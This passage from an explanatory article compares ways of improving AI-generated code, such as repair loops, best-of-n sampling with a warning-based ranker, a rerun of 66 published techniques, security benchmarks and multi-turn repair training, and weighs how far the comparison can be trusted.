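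His loop kept a revision only if it passed the examples in the prompt, but it still reduced correctness on some benchmarks. The 9.94-point drop on HumanEval+ described earlier came from this technique and did not recur on new contest problems. On DeepSWE, whose tasks involve whole projects, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.2% with a single run and 66.2% with the loop.

Feedback without an outside check is even riskier. In another study Kadam describes, researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

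### Five rounds of repair or five fresh attempts

Suppose a model writes a correct function 30% of the time and the user has good tests and five calls to spend. The user can ask for five independent attempts and keep one that passes. Or the user can ask once and spend the other four calls on repairs, which makes five rounds in all:

| How the calls are used | Chance of a correct function |
|---|---|
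| One attempt only | 30% |
| Five independent attempts | 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% |
| One attempt, then repairs that each succeed 20% of the time | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁴ = 71% |
| One attempt, then repairs that each succeed 40% of the time | 1 − 0.7 × 0.6⁴ = 91% |

Repairing code is worthwhile only when a repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. That depends on how informative the feedback is and how strongly the first attempt has committed the model to a wrong idea. A paper could accurately report that repairs with a 20% success rate raised correctness from 30% to 71%, even though the same number of fresh attempts would have raised it further.

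With good feedback, repairing code can work better than generating it again. In the experiment by Rawal and colleagues, one retry with the results of the grading tests raised o3's success rate from 37.8% to 78.1%, which means about 65% of the repairs succeeded. Two independent attempts at the original success rate would have reached only 61%. But users rarely have the grading tests. Kadam cites work by Olausson and colleagues in which a model's repairs of its own code often had only a modest advantage over the same number of new attempts, and sometimes had none.

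Making several independent attempts also relies on good tests. If the tests wrongly accept one in five incorrect functions, then for every 100 attempts they accept the 30 correct ones and 14 of the others. Keeping the first accepted function out of five then gives a correct one 64% of the time, compared with 83% if the tests reject every incorrect function. More attempts can't raise the 64% above 30/44, or 68%.

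### Best-of-n sampling with a ranker

Best-of-n sampling applies the same idea to quality. The software requests n independent programs, discards those that fail the available tests, and uses a ranker to choose from the rest. Kadam's ranker counts analyser warnings, giving more weight to serious ones, and picks the program with the lowest total. If the shop's owner got two working versions of `remove_duplicates`, one with an unused `total` and one without, the ranker would keep the second. The software doesn't pass the warnings to the model, so they can't lead it to delete an input.

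These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Complexity is SonarQube's measure, as in the study of Cursor, and the judge is a language model that rates readability and maintainability from 1 to 5:

| Method | Calls | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Instruction to write good code | 4 | 20.01 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
| Plan first | 4 | 18.71 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
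| Model criticises and revises its own code | 4 | 20.45 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
| Separate reviewer role | 4 | 17.80 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
| Style guides and examples added to the prompt | 4 | 17.32 | 7.66 | 4.52 |
| Analyser loop | 4 | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
| Best of four | 4 | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 |

Every method produces fewer warnings than a single attempt, which is the comparison most studies report. Only the analyser loop produces fewer than best-of-four. The instruction, the plan and the added style guides also used the ranker to choose among four programs, so their higher counts than best-of-four suggest that the additions increased warnings.

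Best-of-four has an unfair advantage on warning counts because its ranker selects for few warnings. Kadam therefore gives more weight to complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks, which gives 16 comparisons with each other method across the four models. Best-of-four was better than each other method, or level within the margin of error, in 13 to 16 of these. The analyser loop had a lower judge's score than best-of-four on every model. It suits a team that has to satisfy a particular analyser, but there is little sign that it makes code easier to read.

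With best-of-n, both Gemma models scored lower on the hidden tests of HumanEval+ as the number of attempts increased. The larger model's score fell from 96.1% with one attempt to 94.0% with four. The ranker tests programs only on the examples in the prompt, so it can choose a wrong program that passes them and has fewer warnings than a correct one.

### Sixty-six published techniques

Because the ten techniques might not have represented the field well, Kadam chose 66 from the literature, favouring the most cited and the recent ones with the largest reported gains, and ran them all on the larger Gemma model. He could first try to reproduce a published figure for 52 of them, and 48 came within 5% of that figure.

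Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 techniques improved the quality they targeted. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error. Twenty-two did clearly worse, and the other 43 were too close to call. With 95% intervals, a technique that is no better than best-of-n will still appear to win about 2.5% of the time, so luck alone would be expected to produce one or two winners among 66.

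The choice of measure can make a security technique look better than it is. Of 29 techniques meant to make code safer, 23 triggered fewer alarms than best-of-n in a detector that looks for insecure patterns, but only six beat best-of-n at producing programs that both worked and resisted attack.

### Current models and the security gap

Kadam also ran a wider test on thirteen models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and the leading models with downloadable weights. The models that solved more contest problems also produced fewer warnings and safer code, with correlations of 0.95 or stronger, but their programs were hardly any more efficient. Switching to a stronger model may therefore improve maintainability as much as any of the techniques does.

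The pattern held on the nine added models. Best-of-four left fewer warnings on all nine than the prompting, planning, reviewing and retrieval methods, and the analyser loop left roughly half as many as best-of-four.

The benefit of extra attempts is much less certain on whole projects. When the software kept the best of four runs, the share of DeepSWE tasks solved rose from 76.6% to 79.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76.4% to 80.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, but fell from 75.2% to 71.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. All three changes are smaller than the 6.7-point margin Kadam calculated for Claude.

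Security remains the largest gap. SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Every leading model passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than the security tests, so they wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. On FrontierCode, the quality criteria lowered their scores by only 1 to 8 points. Anyone who keeps code that handles passwords, payments or files from strangers needs security tests, because passing ordinary tests and having few warnings are weak evidence that the code can withstand attacks.

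### How far to trust the comparison

Kadam is the study's only author, and his employer, Cerby, paid for it. A language model screened the papers and extracted their results, and he reviewed its decisions. When a colleague checked a sample, the two agreed on 80% of the decisions about which full papers to include. These problems affect the review more than the rerun, where equal budgets and published scores leave less room for judgement.

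Claude Opus 5.5 judged readability and was also one of the models under test. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave similar results. Kadam and a colleague also rated several hundred programs without knowing which method had produced them, and found no method clearly better or worse than best-of-four. Their ratings agreed only moderately, so they could have missed small differences in readability. The results for warnings, complexity and judges' scores also included programs that failed their tests, so a method could improve its results by producing short, broken code.

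Most of the tasks were single functions, far smaller than the changes people now ask agents to make. Five attempts at a function take seconds, but five agent runs on a project may cost several dollars and leave someone with five long patches to compare. Kadam gave each method the same number of calls, but some calls use many more tokens than others. The safest conclusion is that anyone who claims a technique improves code should compare it with the same number of independent attempts.

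### Training the model to use feedback

Users can't retrain Claude or GPT, but their makers can, and a team can retrain its own open model. Cleaning the training data reduced smells in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, and the models Kadam trained produced fewer warnings. On the measures that neither the training nor the ranker used, his trained models did about as well as the original models with best-of-four. Each training run took several hours to a few days.

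*MURPHY* (2025) describes a way to train a model to repair its code over several turns. Ordinary GRPO training scores each program on its own, so a failed first attempt gets a low score even if its error message leads straight to the solution. In *MURPHY*, the model writes several programs for a task, and each failed one starts a new branch in which the model sees the test results and tries again. The training software then passes the scores back up the branches to the earlier attempts.

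Suppose a first attempt passes 40% of the tests and its two repairs pass 70% and 100%. One rule gives the first attempt the best score among its repairs, 1.0. The other averages the first attempt's own score with the mean of its repairs' scores, (0.4 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.63. The first rule generally worked better in the experiments.

The researchers trained three small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems each. They let each model revise its code using the results of visible tests, then graded the final version on hidden ones. With up to three attempts, the new method scored up to 6.2 points higher than the best rival training method. The largest gain was for OLMo 2 on HumanEval, from about 46% to 52%. Scores on the first attempt changed little, so the training mainly improved the models' ability to repair their code.

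Training this way takes more computation because the model writes up to 72 programs for each problem. Discarding the less informative branches before updating the model cut the training time per step by 21% and lowered performance by less than one point. The weakest of the three models improved the most, and it is unknown whether a model that already repairs most of its errors would gain as much.
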